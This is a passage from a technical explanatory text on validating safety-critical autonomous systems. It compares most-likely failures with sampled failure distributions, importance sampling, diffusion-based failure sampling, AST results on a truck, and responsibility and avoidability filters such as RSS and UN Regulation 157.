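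The failure probability should also be given as a range. Breitung argues that engineers should give approximate probability distributions instead of precise figures because the models are uncertain. A range is a modest step toward this, and it also helps engineers decide what to measure next. In the drift example, if each standard deviation is known only to within a factor of 2, the failure probability ranges from 8 in a billion to 2.3 in 1,000. If the engineers then measure the sensor and find a standard deviation of 1, the range narrows to between 1.7 in 10,000 and 2.3 in 1,000. The sensor then supplies at least half of the drift in the most likely failure for any gust standard deviation within its range.

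## Comparing one failure with the whole population of failures

Even if the disturbance model is right and the search finds the most probable failure under it, the result is a single run, which can look very different from the failures that happen in operation.

### The likeliest failure and a typical one

In the drift example, the most likely failure is (2, 2), where the aircraft drifts exactly 4 metres. To see typical failures, a tester can draw runs from the disturbance model and keep those that break the requirement, about one run in 430. These drift 4.42 metres on average, with an average gust and an average sensor error of about 2.2 metres each. Individual failures vary widely. In 48 percent of them, the gust and the sensor error differ by more than a metre, and only about 27 percent lie within half a metre of (2, 2).

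The difference grows with the number of disturbances. Suppose the simulator also draws 98 independent noises, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that have no effect on the drift. The most likely failure sets all 98 to zero, because any other value lowers the density without helping to cause the failure. In a sampled failure, they vary as they do in any other run, and each lowers the log density by half a unit on average. Together they lower it by about 49 units, with a standard deviation of 7. The chance that a random run has all 98 noises within 0.1 of zero is less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁷.

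With 100 disturbances, the most likely failure also has a higher density than almost every other run, although only one run in 430 fails. Its log density is −96, compared with about −142 for an ordinary safe run. Each noisy run has a low density, but noisy runs vastly outnumber quiet ones.

The zero disturbance values in the most probable failure show an engineer which disturbances the failure doesn't need. But the replay lacks the noise present in service, so a controller that filters its sensor readings may behave differently than it would with noise.

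One kind of failure can have a lower density than another and still be far more common. Suppose a run has 51 steps and fails if the sensor error exceeds 4 standard deviations at the last step, or 4.2 at any other step. The most likely failure is an error of 4 standard deviations at the last step, which has about 2.3 times the density of an error of 4.2 at another step. But the other 50 steps cause about 95 percent of the failures, so an engineer who fixed only the failure that AST returned would remove about 5 percent of them. The first-order estimate from structural engineering, which uses only the distance to the nearest failure, would give a failure probability of about 3 in 100,000, while the true value is about 70 in 100,000.

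The most likely failure doesn't determine the failure probability, because its density doesn't measure how many other runs fail. The run with the lowest robustness is even less informative about the failure probability, since finding it doesn't involve probabilities.

### Adding up failing paths

In some models each run has an exact probability, so a tester can add up the probabilities of all the failures and compare the total with the probability of one. One such model is a Markov chain, which has a finite number of states and a fixed probability for each move between them. Probabilistic model checkers can check, for example, whether the probability of reaching a failure state in the chain is at most p.

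*Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) shows that finding the most probable failing path is a shortest-path problem. Each move is given a length equal to minus the logarithm of its probability. Adding lengths then corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable path is the shortest one, and a standard algorithm such as Dijkstra's finds it exactly. AST also maximizes a sum of log probabilities, but it has no model of the states and the moves between them, so it isn't guaranteed to find the most probable path.

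The most probable failing path usually can't refute the claim that the failure probability is at most p, because its probability may be far below p. Han and colleagues define a counterexample to such a claim as a set of failing paths whose probabilities add up to more than p. In one of their examples, p is 0.5 and the most probable failing paths have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.09. No single path exceeds 0.5, but the first three total 0.55. Their algorithm lists failing paths from most to least probable and stops once the total exceeds p, which gives a counterexample with the fewest possible paths.

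Even the smallest set of paths that forms a counterexample can be large. Han and colleagues describe a tiny Markov chain with one loop whose smallest counterexample contains 689 paths, so no single path is very informative. For a protocol in which four computers elect a leader, the sets grew to millions of paths. *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* (Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, 2014) surveys ways to compute such sets and represent them compactly.

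Ranking single paths by probability can also point to the wrong part of the system. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum, 2008) gives an example of a chain with two branches that both end in the unwanted state. The system takes the left branch with probability 0.4 and the right with probability 0.6. On the left, it soon leaves a loop, so a few paths carry most of the 0.4, and the most probable of them has probability 0.2. On the right, it can go round a loop many times, which spreads the 0.6 over a great many paths, the most probable of which has probability 0.006. The six most probable paths all go left, but even a perfect repair of the left branch would leave a failure probability of at least 0.6.

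Andrés and colleagues solve this by grouping paths that differ only in how they move around loops and reporting each group's total probability. The engineer then sees a group on the right with probability 0.6 and a group on the left with probability 0.4. In a simulator with continuous disturbances, the paths can't be listed and their probabilities added up, so testers estimate each group's probability by sampling.

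### The failure distribution

The failure distribution is the disturbance model restricted to the runs that fail:

p*(x) = p(x) / P_fail if f(x) ∉ ψ, and 0 otherwise.

Dividing by the failure probability makes the total probability equal to 1. If the disturbance model is right, a sample from the failure distribution p* contains each kind of failure about as often as it would occur among real failures. In the drift example, the hidden software fault causes about one failure in 43,000, so 1,000 sampled failures have only about a 2 percent chance of including it. Sampling from p* is therefore as poor a way to find that fault as searching for the most likely failure.

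Drawing random runs and keeping the failures gives exact samples, but it takes more runs as the system gets safer. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, needed 1,000 true failures of a simulated lunar lander to check their own method. The lander missed its pad about 6 times in 10 million runs, so they simulated two billion runs, which would have taken a single processor core 520 days.

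Markov chain Monte Carlo takes less computation. At each step it proposes a change to the disturbances in the current run, then accepts or rejects the change under a rule that makes it visit runs in proportion to their density. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) uses a variant called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the density to take long steps. This variant requires calculating the slope through the simulator and the controller, so it cannot be used on black boxes such as the compiled ACAS X software.

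Every safe run also has a density of zero under the failure distribution, so a chain in the safe region has no slope to follow. Delecki and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty of Δ²/2ε from the log density, where Δ is the distance to failure and ε is a small constant, between 0.01 and 0.1 in their tests. Failing runs have Δ = 0, so they keep their proper proportions. However, some samples are now safe runs, which the tester would discard. In the drift example, these would make up about 60 percent of samples with ε = 0.1 and about 25 percent with ε = 0.01. A smaller ε leaves fewer samples to discard but makes the slope steeper and harder to follow.

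The method was efficient on a pendulum balanced by a neural network, where 98 percent of its samples were failures, compared with 0.3 percent of random runs. The proportions of different kinds of failure in its samples look less accurate. Random failures come straight from the failure distribution, and about 30 of them had an average log density of −18.4, while the chains' failures averaged −24.7. The pendulum can fall in two directions, and falls in the unlikely direction averaged −28.1. The chains probably drew too many of these, though differences in run length may also have contributed. Chains seldom cross from one kind of failure to another, so Delecki and colleagues started several from different points. The starting points therefore influence how many samples show each kind. If two chains out of ten started inside the drift example's software fault and stayed there, a fifth of the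 samples would show a fault that causes one in 43,000 failures.

In *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, Dawson and Fan (2023) also run several chains, and raise the weight on failure gradually from zero so that the chains can spread out before the separate kinds of failure become isolated. They weight each run by its density times e to the power of a cost, such as the drift. This target differs from the failure distribution because it favours severe outcomes but doesn't require a failure. In the drift example, the samples would be centred on (1, 1), and 92 percent of them would be safe.

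### Learning to generate failures

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues removed the need for slopes. Their method, diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), trains a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps. They give the network a robustness value along with the noise, so that it learns which disturbances lead to which robustness. The training runs in rounds:

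1. Draw runs from the disturbance model, simulate them, record their robustness and train the network on all of them.
2. Set a threshold so that a fixed share of the runs, 30 or 50 percent, fall below it.
3. Ask the network for disturbances with robustness between the threshold and the failure level, simulate them and add them to the data.
4. Train the network again, this time only on the runs collected so far that fall below the threshold. Then lower the threshold to match the new runs and return to step 3, until the threshold reaches the failure level.

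Only step 1 uses the disturbance model directly. After that, the network has to preserve the right proportions from round to round, and no step corrects it if it drifts from them, which is why the comparison with true failures matters.

Delecki and colleagues made that comparison with two scores, density and coverage. Density is high when the generated failures fall where true failures are common, and it can exceed 1. Coverage is the share of true failures that have at least one generated failure nearby. They also ran AST and the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the failures found so far. Here that distribution was a mixture of two normal distributions. The table shows results for the lander, where the disturbances are 400 numbers, and for an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, where they are 1,200.

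| Test | Method | Runs that fail | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | DiFS | 67% | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Lander | Cross-entropy | 0% | | |
| Lander | AST | 91% | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| F-16 | DiFS | 69% | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy | 42% | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| F-16 | AST | 41% | 0.16 | 0.002 |

On the lander, AST's runs failed most often but covered almost none of the true failures. Low coverage is hardly a fair criticism of a method that looks for a single run, but a tester who treated 1,000 AST failures as a sample of all failures would be badly misled.

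In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Wang, Schlichting and colleagues extended the method to varying starting positions. Their simulated car crosses an intersection while another vehicle arrives from one of four directions, and sensor errors distort the car's view of that vehicle. They trained one diffusion model per direction and compared it with a cross-entropy method that fits a single normal distribution. For vehicles from the east, the diffusion model scored 0.89 on density and 0.78 on coverage. The cross-entropy method scored 0.64 and 0.38, and produced far too many failures in two regions where true failures are rare.

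The diffusion model was weaker in some of the other directions. For vehicles from the west its coverage was only 0.43, so more than half of the true failures had no generated failure near them. For the north, 1.3 percent of the cross-entropy method's runs failed, against 0.5 percent of the diffusion model's, but the cross-entropy method covered about half as many of the true failures. Wang and colleagues see a trade-off between failure rate and coverage, since a generator that tries unusual disturbances will produce more safe runs. For the south, where random runs fail about 1.5 times in a million, the cross-entropy method found no failures, while 21 percent of the diffusion model's runs failed.

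A follow-up, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* by Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), explains why each direction has its own model. With a single model, failures from the north soon dominated the training data, and the model missed the other directions. Some of this imbalance would also appear in a faithful sample. If the other vehicle comes from each direction equally often, the random runs imply that 87 percent of all failures involve the north and about 2 in 1,000 the south. A tester who wants examples from every direction has to sample each one separately and record how common its failures are.

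### Estimating the failure probability from a known failure

A single failure can still help to estimate the failure probability, through importance sampling. The tester draws runs from a different distribution q, called the proposal, that fails more often, and corrects for this by weighting each failure:

P_fail ≈ (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the failing runs among N draws from q.

*HOLMES* (2026), a paper on how often manufacturing variations break a circuit, points out that the best possible proposal is the failure distribution itself. Every weight would then equal P_fail, but the tester would have to know P_fail to calculate the weights. A practical substitute is to centre the disturbance model on the most likely failure. The table shows how many runs of the drift example this needs to reduce the standard error to 10 percent of the true value. It counts only ordinary failures.

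| Centre of the proposal | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| (0, 0), the disturbance model itself | 42,700 |
| (2, 2), the most likely failure | 320 |
| (2.5, 1.5) | 590 |
| (3, 1) | 3,000 |
| (4, 4), the worst ordinary violation | 15,400 |
| (4, 0) | 1.25 million |

According to the handbook chapter *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling*, approximate knowledge of the most likely failure may be enough to place the centre, because the random draws also cover the points around it. A badly placed centre can be much worse than plain random sampling, however. A proposal centred on (4, 0) is about 29 times less efficient, because it seldom draws the failures with weak gusts, and those carry very large weights.

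The estimate is wrong when the proposal misses failures that are common under the disturbance model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on rare outputs of language models, calls this under-coverage and warns of huge weights and a collapsing estimate. In the drift example, the same problem can occur without any huge weights appearing in the sample. Suppose the tester's search found the software fault first, and the tester centred the proposal on (−3.5, −3.5). About a quarter of the draws would land in the fault. After 1,000 runs the estimate would be about 5 in 100 million, with an apparent standard error of about 15 percent. The true failure probability is about 43,000 times higher, but the tester would never see an ordinary failure, because the proposal produces one only about 4 times in 10¹⁵ draws.

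*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a standard safeguard, drawing some of the runs from the original disturbance model. If a tenth of the runs come from that model, no weight can exceed 10. Missed failures are still hard to find. In the example above, only 100 of 1,000 runs would come from the disturbance model, with about a 21 percent chance of an ordinary failure among them. It would take 10,000 runs in total to expect two. But when one appeared, the estimate would jump and the tester would know that something was wrong.

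Another option is to use several proposals at once. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes a method that moves a set of proposals towards failure as the threshold tightens and gives later rounds more weight in the final estimate. The method needs at least one proposal to end up near each important kind of failure.

Disturbances that have no effect can also make the estimate unreliable. If the proposal draws the 98 irrelevant noises from their original distribution, they cancel out of the weights. If it draws them with a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1, the average squared weight grows by a factor of about 100 million, and if the standard deviation is below about 0.71, the variance of the weights is infinite. A policy that has learned to choose small disturbances might easily shrink the noises this much. A search program's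 own policy is therefore usually a poor proposal, even when it produces a failure in nearly every run.

### AST and DiFS on a commercial truck

Warner and colleagues ran AST and DiFS on the same commercial truck software with the same sensor noise model. They gave each method 1,000 training runs, then tested it on 300 more.

| | Random | AST | DiFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
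| Runs ending in a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log density | | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Average squared closing speed | | 165 | 115 |
| Time per collision | | 70 seconds | 26 minutes |
| Computing cost per collision | | $0.02 | $0.52 |

AST used about a twentieth of the computation per collision, and its collisions were more severe. But although AST looks for the most likely failure, the log density of its failures was about 1,380 lower than that of the failures from DiFS. As the irrelevant noises in the drift example show, the most likely failure in a problem with many disturbances should be much denser than a sampled one, because it leaves out every disturbance that isn't needed to cause it. AST's failures were far less dense than the sampled ones, so they can't have been close to the most likely failure.

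Run length could account for some of the gap, since AST's totals would include more steps if its collisions came later than those from DiFS. But at a similar density per step, AST's runs would have to be almost twice as long to explain the whole gap, which seems unlikely when both methods simulate the same cut-in. Warner and colleagues don't give the lengths. Averages per step, or totals with the log density of an undisturbed run subtracted, would show how much of the gap comes from run length.

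The reward is a more plausible cause. In the main tests, AST lost 5,000 points plus 1,000 times the closest distance to the other vehicle whenever a run ended without a collision. As in the crosswalk tests, likelihood therefore mattered little until most runs ended in a collision. AST had only 1,000 training runs to reach that point and then improve likelihood. Its average log density was −4,506 during training and −2,870 afterwards, so it was probably still improving when training stopped.

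Before the main tests, Warner and colleagues tried different settings for 300 runs each. With a fixed penalty of 500 for a safe run, 45 percent of runs collided, at an average log density of −2,465. With a penalty of 10,000, 96 percent collided, at −5,360. A smaller penalty generally gave likelier disturbances and fewer collisions, but single training runs this short are noisy, and the values in between did not all follow that trend. A penalty of 1,000 gave more collisions and likelier disturbances than 500, and 5,000 did worse than 1,000 on both measures. At the two learning rates that worked worst, 3 percent of runs collided and the log densities were −1,186 and −1,885, close to DiFS on both measures.

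AST also suffered from mode collapse, meaning that its failures all followed much the same pattern. Warner and colleagues examined 300 of them with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most. They grouped the results into three clusters and converted each cluster back into a typical sequence of sensor errors. To cause this collision, the errors have to shift the other vehicle's apparent position to the left. The AST sequences first shifted it to the right, which made the run less likely without helping to cause the crash. In the most likely failure, those rightward errors would be zero.

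The repeated pattern is still useful. The typical sequences caused collisions in every scenario tested when Warner and colleagues replayed them. The trained AST policy also caused a collision in all 200 runs where the other vehicle cut in 5 metres nearer or farther away. So AST had found a weakness that doesn't depend on the exact starting position, even though its examples of that weakness were unlikely.

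The DiFS results are closer to what the noise model would produce, but they rest on nine collisions, some of which no braking could have prevented. The testers couldn't score the results' density or coverage because the random runs produced no true failures for comparison. The 3.1 percent is the share of DiFS's runs that failed, so it isn't the probability of failure under the noise model. To estimate that probability, the testers would have to weight each collision by its density under the noise model divided by its density under the trained network. Without that calculation, the best available figure is the upper limit of about 0.15 percent from the 2,000 random runs.

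## Deciding what an implausible failure is worth

Searches often return failures that look absurd, such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. The tester can fix the system, change the test or discard the failure. Probability alone isn't enough to choose between these, because a very rare failure can expose a fault that takes an hour to repair, and a fairly common one can be a collision that no controller could have prevented.

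### Six questions

1. Does the failure replay? Run the saved disturbances again, then repeat with a shorter time step and with small changes to the disturbances. If a shorter time step removes the failure, it is probably a numerical error.
2. Is the input physically possible? Compare each disturbance, and how fast it changes, with what the weather, the hardware or other drivers can do.
3. Is the simulator valid there? Find out whether anyone has compared it with measurements under similar conditions. If nobody has, the failure is a reason to take measurements.
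4. Could any controller have avoided the failure? Go back to the moment when the danger became detectable and let a controller brake or climb as hard as the machine allows.
5. Which disturbances did the failure need? Set them to their normal values, singly and in groups, and rerun.
6. Does a milder or commoner version also fail? Search near the reduced failure for a likelier one.

If the answer to question 2 or 3 is no, the inquiry should continue, because an impossible run may resemble a possible one that fails in the same way.

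### The hidden fault in the drift example

Suppose a search returns a failure at (−3.6, −3.6), where the aircraft drifts 10 metres towards the obstacle. The failure recurs on replay and persists when either value changes by 5 centimetres. Neither disturbance is remarkable alone, since the disturbance model produces a gust below −3.5 about once in 4,300 runs and a sensor error below −3.5 equally often. Both occur together only about once in 18 million runs.

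At (−3.45, −3.6) the aircraft drifts 7 metres away from the obstacle. A difference of 15 centimetres in one disturbance therefore moves the aircraft by 17 metres. Wind doesn't behave like that, so either the controller or the simulator must have switched from one rule to another. To find out which, the tester can feed the recorded sensor readings to the controller outside the simulator and compare its commands.

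If the controller is responsible, we can also answer question 4 from the neighbouring run, since the same controller handled almost the same conditions. The fault requires both disturbances, because setting either to zero gives a harmless drift of −3.6 metres. Shrinking both values by 3 percent also avoids the fault, so it has no milder version.

At 10,000 runs a day, the model predicts this failure about once in five years. If a storm drove both disturbances equally, the failure would happen about twice a day. The tester may not know which rate is closer to the truth, but the repair is worth making in either case because it takes little work and doesn't change how the aircraft flies in ordinary runs, which never reach the faulty rule.

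The worst ordinary violation, (4, 4), needs a different answer. Preventing it would require a better sensor or stronger control in every flight, and a similar failure at (2, 2) is much more common. The tester should report (2, 2) and use it to decide whether the aircraft needs the improvement.

### A car told to brake and accelerate at once

The automatic-transmission benchmark allows inputs that press the throttle and brake together. *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification* (Zhang, 2020) reports that the falsification program Breach, run without any rule about the pedals, found 264 counterexamples to 13 requirements. Only three of them never had both pedals pressed at once. That rule is strict, since the slightest touch of the brake under throttle breaks it, but only 21 passed a looser rule that at every moment either the throttle had to be at most 20 or the brake at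 most 50.

Zhang then imposed the strict rule on the search in three ways. The first wrote it into the requirement, as "if the driver never presses both pedals, then the speed stays below 120". The second ranked inputs by how nearly they obeyed the rule, then by robustness. The third did the same but skipped the simulation until an input obeyed the rule, to save time. None of the three was best for every requirement, but together they broke 12 of the 13. For the speed limit of 120, only one of 30 counterexamples from the unrestricted search obeyed the rule, but writing the rule into the requirement produced a counterexample that obeyed it in 18 of 30 attempts. A tester who had discarded the two-pedal failures as unrealistic would have missed realistic failures of nearly every requirement.

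The exception was a requirement that the car either keep its speed below 100 for 29 seconds or keep it above 70 during the following second. The unrestricted search broke this requirement in 18 of 30 attempts, and the restricted searches broke it in none of 90. Breaking it takes a fast run followed by hard braking, which shouldn't require pressing both pedals at once. Under another rule, which required one pedal's value to be more than three times the other's, two of the methods broke it a total of seven times. The strict rule probably only made the violation harder to find.

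For the speed limit, the tester can answer question 5 by setting the brake to zero. Braking slows the car, so the failure should remain. A failure that does need both pedals is still physically possible, because a driver can use two feet or a throttle can stick. The tester then has to check whether the simulated engine and brakes behave like real ones when they work against each other. Many real cars cut the throttle when the driver brakes, so the failure may also show that the tested design lacks this protection.

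Writing an assumption into a requirement can go wrong in two ways. First, an exact condition such as "throttle = 0" never has a positive margin, so the robustness of the combined requirement cannot fall below zero unless the tester allows a small tolerance. Second, if the assumption covers the whole run, a car that breaks the speed limit at second 10 is excused when the simulated driver touches both pedals at second 25. The tester should require the assumption to hold only until the failure.

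### Isolating the disturbances responsible

Question 5 becomes difficult when a run has many disturbances, because several may matter only in combination. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, address this with a theory of what caused one particular event, rather than what tends to cause such events. In their example, a neural network steers a simulated car along a track with obstacles. Given a crash, they look for a set of obstacles that reproduces it when all the others are removed, and that can't be made smaller without losing the crash. They call this set a sufficient explanation. The reproduced crash has to be of the same type as the original, since removing one obstacle may send the car into another.

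Trying every combination is slow, because 20 obstacles have more than a million subsets. The faster algorithm therefore starts with the obstacles that have the most responsibility. An obstacle's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest group that includes it and in which every member must be removed to change the outcome. An obstacle whose removal alone would have prevented the crash scores 1.

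In the drift example, both disturbances at (2, 2) have a responsibility of 1, because setting either to zero prevents the failure. At (4, 4), setting either to zero leaves a drift of 4 metres, which is still a failure. Each disturbance is enough by itself to explain the failure and has a responsibility of one half. A tester who only removed disturbances one at a time would conclude that neither was needed. Larger violations are more likely to have redundant causes like these, so reducing a failure to a marginal one first makes it easier to explain.

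This method treats an obstacle as either present or absent. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, also consider how far an obstacle would have to move for the crash not to happen. In two driving simulators, using this distance guided the search for explanations better than the present-or-absent version did. The distance is also useful on its own. At (−3.6, −3.6) in the drift example, changing one disturbance by 0.1 metres prevents the failure, while at (4, 4) both disturbances would have to fall by more than 2 metres. When a tiny change would prevent a severe failure, there is good reason to look for a faulty rule in the software.

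Both papers assume that only the environment varies between runs. In a simulator with random noise, the tester has to save and replay the noise, or a crash may disappear for reasons unrelated to the obstacle. For long noise sequences, treating a second or two of noise as one disturbance also helps, because removing a single reading rarely changes anything.

### Filtering by responsibility

Testers of self-driving cars often automate question 4 with responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that prevents all collisions if everyone follows them. RSS defines a minimum safe distance between two road users. When they come closer than that, each must respond in a set way, for example by braking at a minimum rate. A car that responds properly is not responsible for the collision. For a car following another, the minimum distance is

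d = v₁r + ½ar² + (v₁ + ra)² / (2b) − v₂² / (2B), or zero if this is negative.

Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, r is the response time, a is the maximum rate at which the rear car may accelerate during that time, b is the minimum rate at which it must then brake, and B is the maximum rate at which the front car can brake.

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) introduced RSS into AST because ordinary AST kept finding collisions that the car could not have avoided. In one test, two cars approached a crosswalk with two pedestrians. Ordinary AST returned 25 failures, all caused by pedestrians, who typically walked up to a car that had already stopped.

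They tested the RSS reward on a simpler case with one car and one pedestrian. A collision counted as a failure only if the car had broken the rules for more than a chosen share of the run. Without this condition, the car was blameless in the most common kind of collision. With it, the car broke the rules in every collision, and in most of them for over a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors led the car to drive straight into a pedestrian who had stepped out in front of it, which is a failure an engineer can work on. (The printed reward penalizes a run without a counted failure more heavily when the car broke more rules, the reverse of the stated purpose, so anyone reusing it should check the sign.)

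In the crosswalk test with two cars, Corso and colleagues tried a milder remedy, giving AST a bonus for failures unlike those it had already found. AST returned 15 failures caused by pedestrians, four in which a car didn't brake enough for a pedestrian, and six in which the second car followed the first too closely. The bonus doesn't remove any failures, so the tester still has to sort the results.

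RSS can also replace the requirement being tested. In *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020) wrote the RSS rules in STL and compared them with a plain rule against coming too close to another vehicle. They simulated a car on a highway with two others, choosing tests at random or by a search that minimized the robustness of either the RSS rules or the plain rule.

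| How the tests were chosen | Tests | Break the plain rule | Break RSS | Break only the plain rule | Break only RSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | 594 | 229 | 384 | 19 |
| Search on the plain rule | 1,000 | 980 | 594 | 406 | 20 |
| Search on RSS | 350 | 300 | 58 | 243 | 1 |

Hekmatnejad and colleagues call the 384 random tests that broke only the plain rule meaningless and the 19 that broke only RSS meaningful. The 19 are useful because the car drove improperly and avoided breaking the plain rule only by luck. Oddly, searching on RSS broke RSS in only 17 percent of tests, fewer than random testing did, while searching on the plain rule broke RSS in 59 percent. The RSS formula mixes distances, speeds and accelerations, so its robustness may have guided the search poorly. On this evidence, a tester who wants RSS violations should search on the plain rule and apply RSS to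 the results.

The 384 discarded tests deserve more suspicion, because the result depends on the parameters in the RSS formula. Hekmatnejad and colleagues chose theirs for demonstration and warn that they may be unrealistic. As printed, the front car can brake at no more than 2.5 metres per second squared, while the rear car must brake at 4 or more. With both cars travelling at 25 metres per second, the formula gives a safe distance of zero. If the front car could brake at 8, the safe distance would be 67 metres, and a car following 10 metres behind would be much too close. Corso and colleagues also warn that the parameters affect which failures AST finds.

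Even with well-chosen parameters, RSS discards collisions in which the car obeyed the rules but could have done more, such as steering around a driver who cut in. The 2021 survey by Corso and colleagues describes a related filter that penalizes a search when other drivers break domain-specific constraints such as traffic laws. This makes the tests more orderly but removes many of the situations a defensive driver learns to handle.

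### Filtering by braking limits

A simpler way to judge avoidability is to calculate how hard the vehicle would have had to brake. For the commercial truck, Warner and colleagues called a collision unavoidable if the required deceleration exceeded 7 metres per second squared, the limit of the truck's brakes. Diffusion-based sampling found nine collisions. Four were unavoidable by this test, and Warner and colleagues attributed the other five to the planner.

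The result depends on when the tester does the calculation. For a vehicle straight ahead, the required deceleration is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap. This grows without bound as the gap shrinks to zero, so any such collision would look unavoidable an instant before impact. In the truck tests, the required deceleration passed the limit an average of 0.23 seconds before impact, while the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds an average of 2.24 seconds before impact. A truck braking at the limit slows by 14 metres per second in two seconds, and the sampled collisions had a typical closing speed of about 11 metres per second. Some of the four might therefore have been avoidable if the truck had braked at the first sign of danger.

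But the truck didn't receive the other vehicle's true position, because the search had distorted it. A controller with perfect sensors might have braked in time, but perhaps no controller could have done so with the readings the truck received. For the same reason, the other five may be partly failures of perception. A tester should rerun each collision twice with a reference controller, once with the true positions and once with the distorted ones. If only the run with true positions avoids the collision, the engineers should work on the sensors. The braking limit also ignores steering, so it can discard collisions that a lane change would have prevented.

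### When rare failures mislead

Investigating unavoidable collisions wastes engineers' time, but simulator errors can lead engineers to change a system that works. Simple vehicle models, for example, let a tyre's sideways force keep growing as the tyre slips, whereas a real tyre loses grip. Searches for the lowest robustness often end at the edge of the input set, where such errors are largest and measurements are scarcest. A search for likely failures avoids only the errors that take unlikely disturbances to trigger, so if the simulator is wrong in light wind, this search may find that error first.

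Depth of violation is also a poor way to rank defects. The fault in the drift example exceeds the limit by 6 metres, and the worst ordinary failure exceeds it by 4. A typical ordinary failure exceeds it by only 0.4 metres, but ordinary failures are about 43,000 times as common as the fault. Over many flights, they add up to about 3,000 times as many metres beyond the limit. That comparison would change if a 6-metre excess caused deaths and a 0.4-metre one caused only minor damage, but then the tester should rank defects by harm, which robustness doesn't measure.

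The worst mistake is to retune a controller for a rare case in a way that degrades its everyday behaviour. Suppose the aircraft in the drift example alerts the pilot whenever it expects a drift of more than 3 metres. Under the disturbance model, it would alert in 1.7 percent of runs, and 14 percent of those alerts would come before a real failure. Lowering the threshold to 2 metres, to give more warning of a violent gust, would produce alerts in 7.9 percent of runs, and only 3 percent of those would come before a failure. Pilots who learn that alerts are usually false may respond more slowly to a true one. Lee and colleagues note that nuisance alerts from TCAS were already expected to rise sharply as air traffic grew denser.

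### When rare failures inform

Software faults are the clearest case, because repairing them rarely involves such a trade. Strange failures also reveal wrong requirements and mistakes in formulas. If a pedestrian can break a car's safety requirement by walking into the car while it is parked, the requirement is about the pedestrian as much as the car. The plain rule that Hekmatnejad and colleagues print joins its conditions for the two other vehicles with "and", so as written the car breaks it only by being too close to both at once. Their software probably used "or", since 594 of 1,000 random tests broke the rule. Replaying a single near-collision with one vehicle would have shown which it used.

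An attacker who controls one input can make a rare combination much more likely. If someone can falsify the position signal in the drift example but can't control the wind, they can set the sensor error to −3.6 and wait for a gust below −3.5. The chance of triggering the fault rises from one in 18 million runs to one in 4,300. The natural disturbance model isn't useful for the attacker's part of the failure, but an input set can describe what the attacker is able to do.

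The same applies to operating conditions that nobody has recorded. Before a truck's first winter in a new region, its makers can't estimate how often ice and fog occur together on its routes, but they can set limits on both and see what fails. Even when nothing fails, the lowest robustness they find gives them a measured margin. If the drift example had a 9-metre limit and no fault, the worst drift in the input set would be 8 metres, and the engineers would know that extreme wind and an extreme sensor error together leave a margin of 1 metre.

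### The argument over worst-case search

The main argument for searching without a disturbance model is that errors in such a model, which matter most for very safe systems, can't affect the results.

The best reply is that the input set is itself a judgement about what can happen, and a cruder one, since its limits often determine which failure is worst. A tester can reduce this dependence by starting with a small input set and enlarging it until the first failure appears. In the drift example, the first failure appears at (2, 2), when the limits on both disturbances reach 2 metres, and it is also the most likely failure. The fault appears once the limits pass 3.5. But the tester must decide how fast to widen each limit. If the limit on sensor errors is always half the limit on gusts, the first failure is at (2.67, 1.33). So a tester can avoid probabilities, but needs some view of the relative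 size of the disturbances to say which failure comes first.

A collision can be quite likely under the model and still be impossible for the car to prevent. Ordinary AST rewards likelihood, yet all 25 failures it returned were caused by pedestrians. Supporters of likelihood search argue that it spares engineers irrelevant cases, such as an oncoming car that swerves at the last moment. It does remove violent and improbable disturbances, but a pedestrian can approach a stopped car without moving violently.

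A defender of likelihood search could fairly blame the pedestrian model, since real pedestrians see a stopped car and go around it. A model in which pedestrians react to cars would make such failures rarer, but it would require data on how pedestrians behave at close range, which testers usually lack. Checking avoidability with a reference controller is easier and works with either search.

### Foreseeable and preventable collisions

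UN Regulation 157 sets a standard for which failures matter in automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane without the driver's constant attention. Its original text, as reproduced by the legal research service Lexploria, prohibits an active system from causing "any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The system must also avoid a collision whenever it can do so safely without causing another. This is stricter than RSS, under which a car may be blameless in a collision that it could have avoided.

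An amended version, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), took effect in January 2023. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed rewording the paragraph on collisions in both versions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the proposal would also require the system to be free of unreasonable risks to occupants and other road users, while keeping the words "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The changes that the responsible UN working party sent forward in September for a vote in March 2027 concern safety management and approval across several countries, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026).

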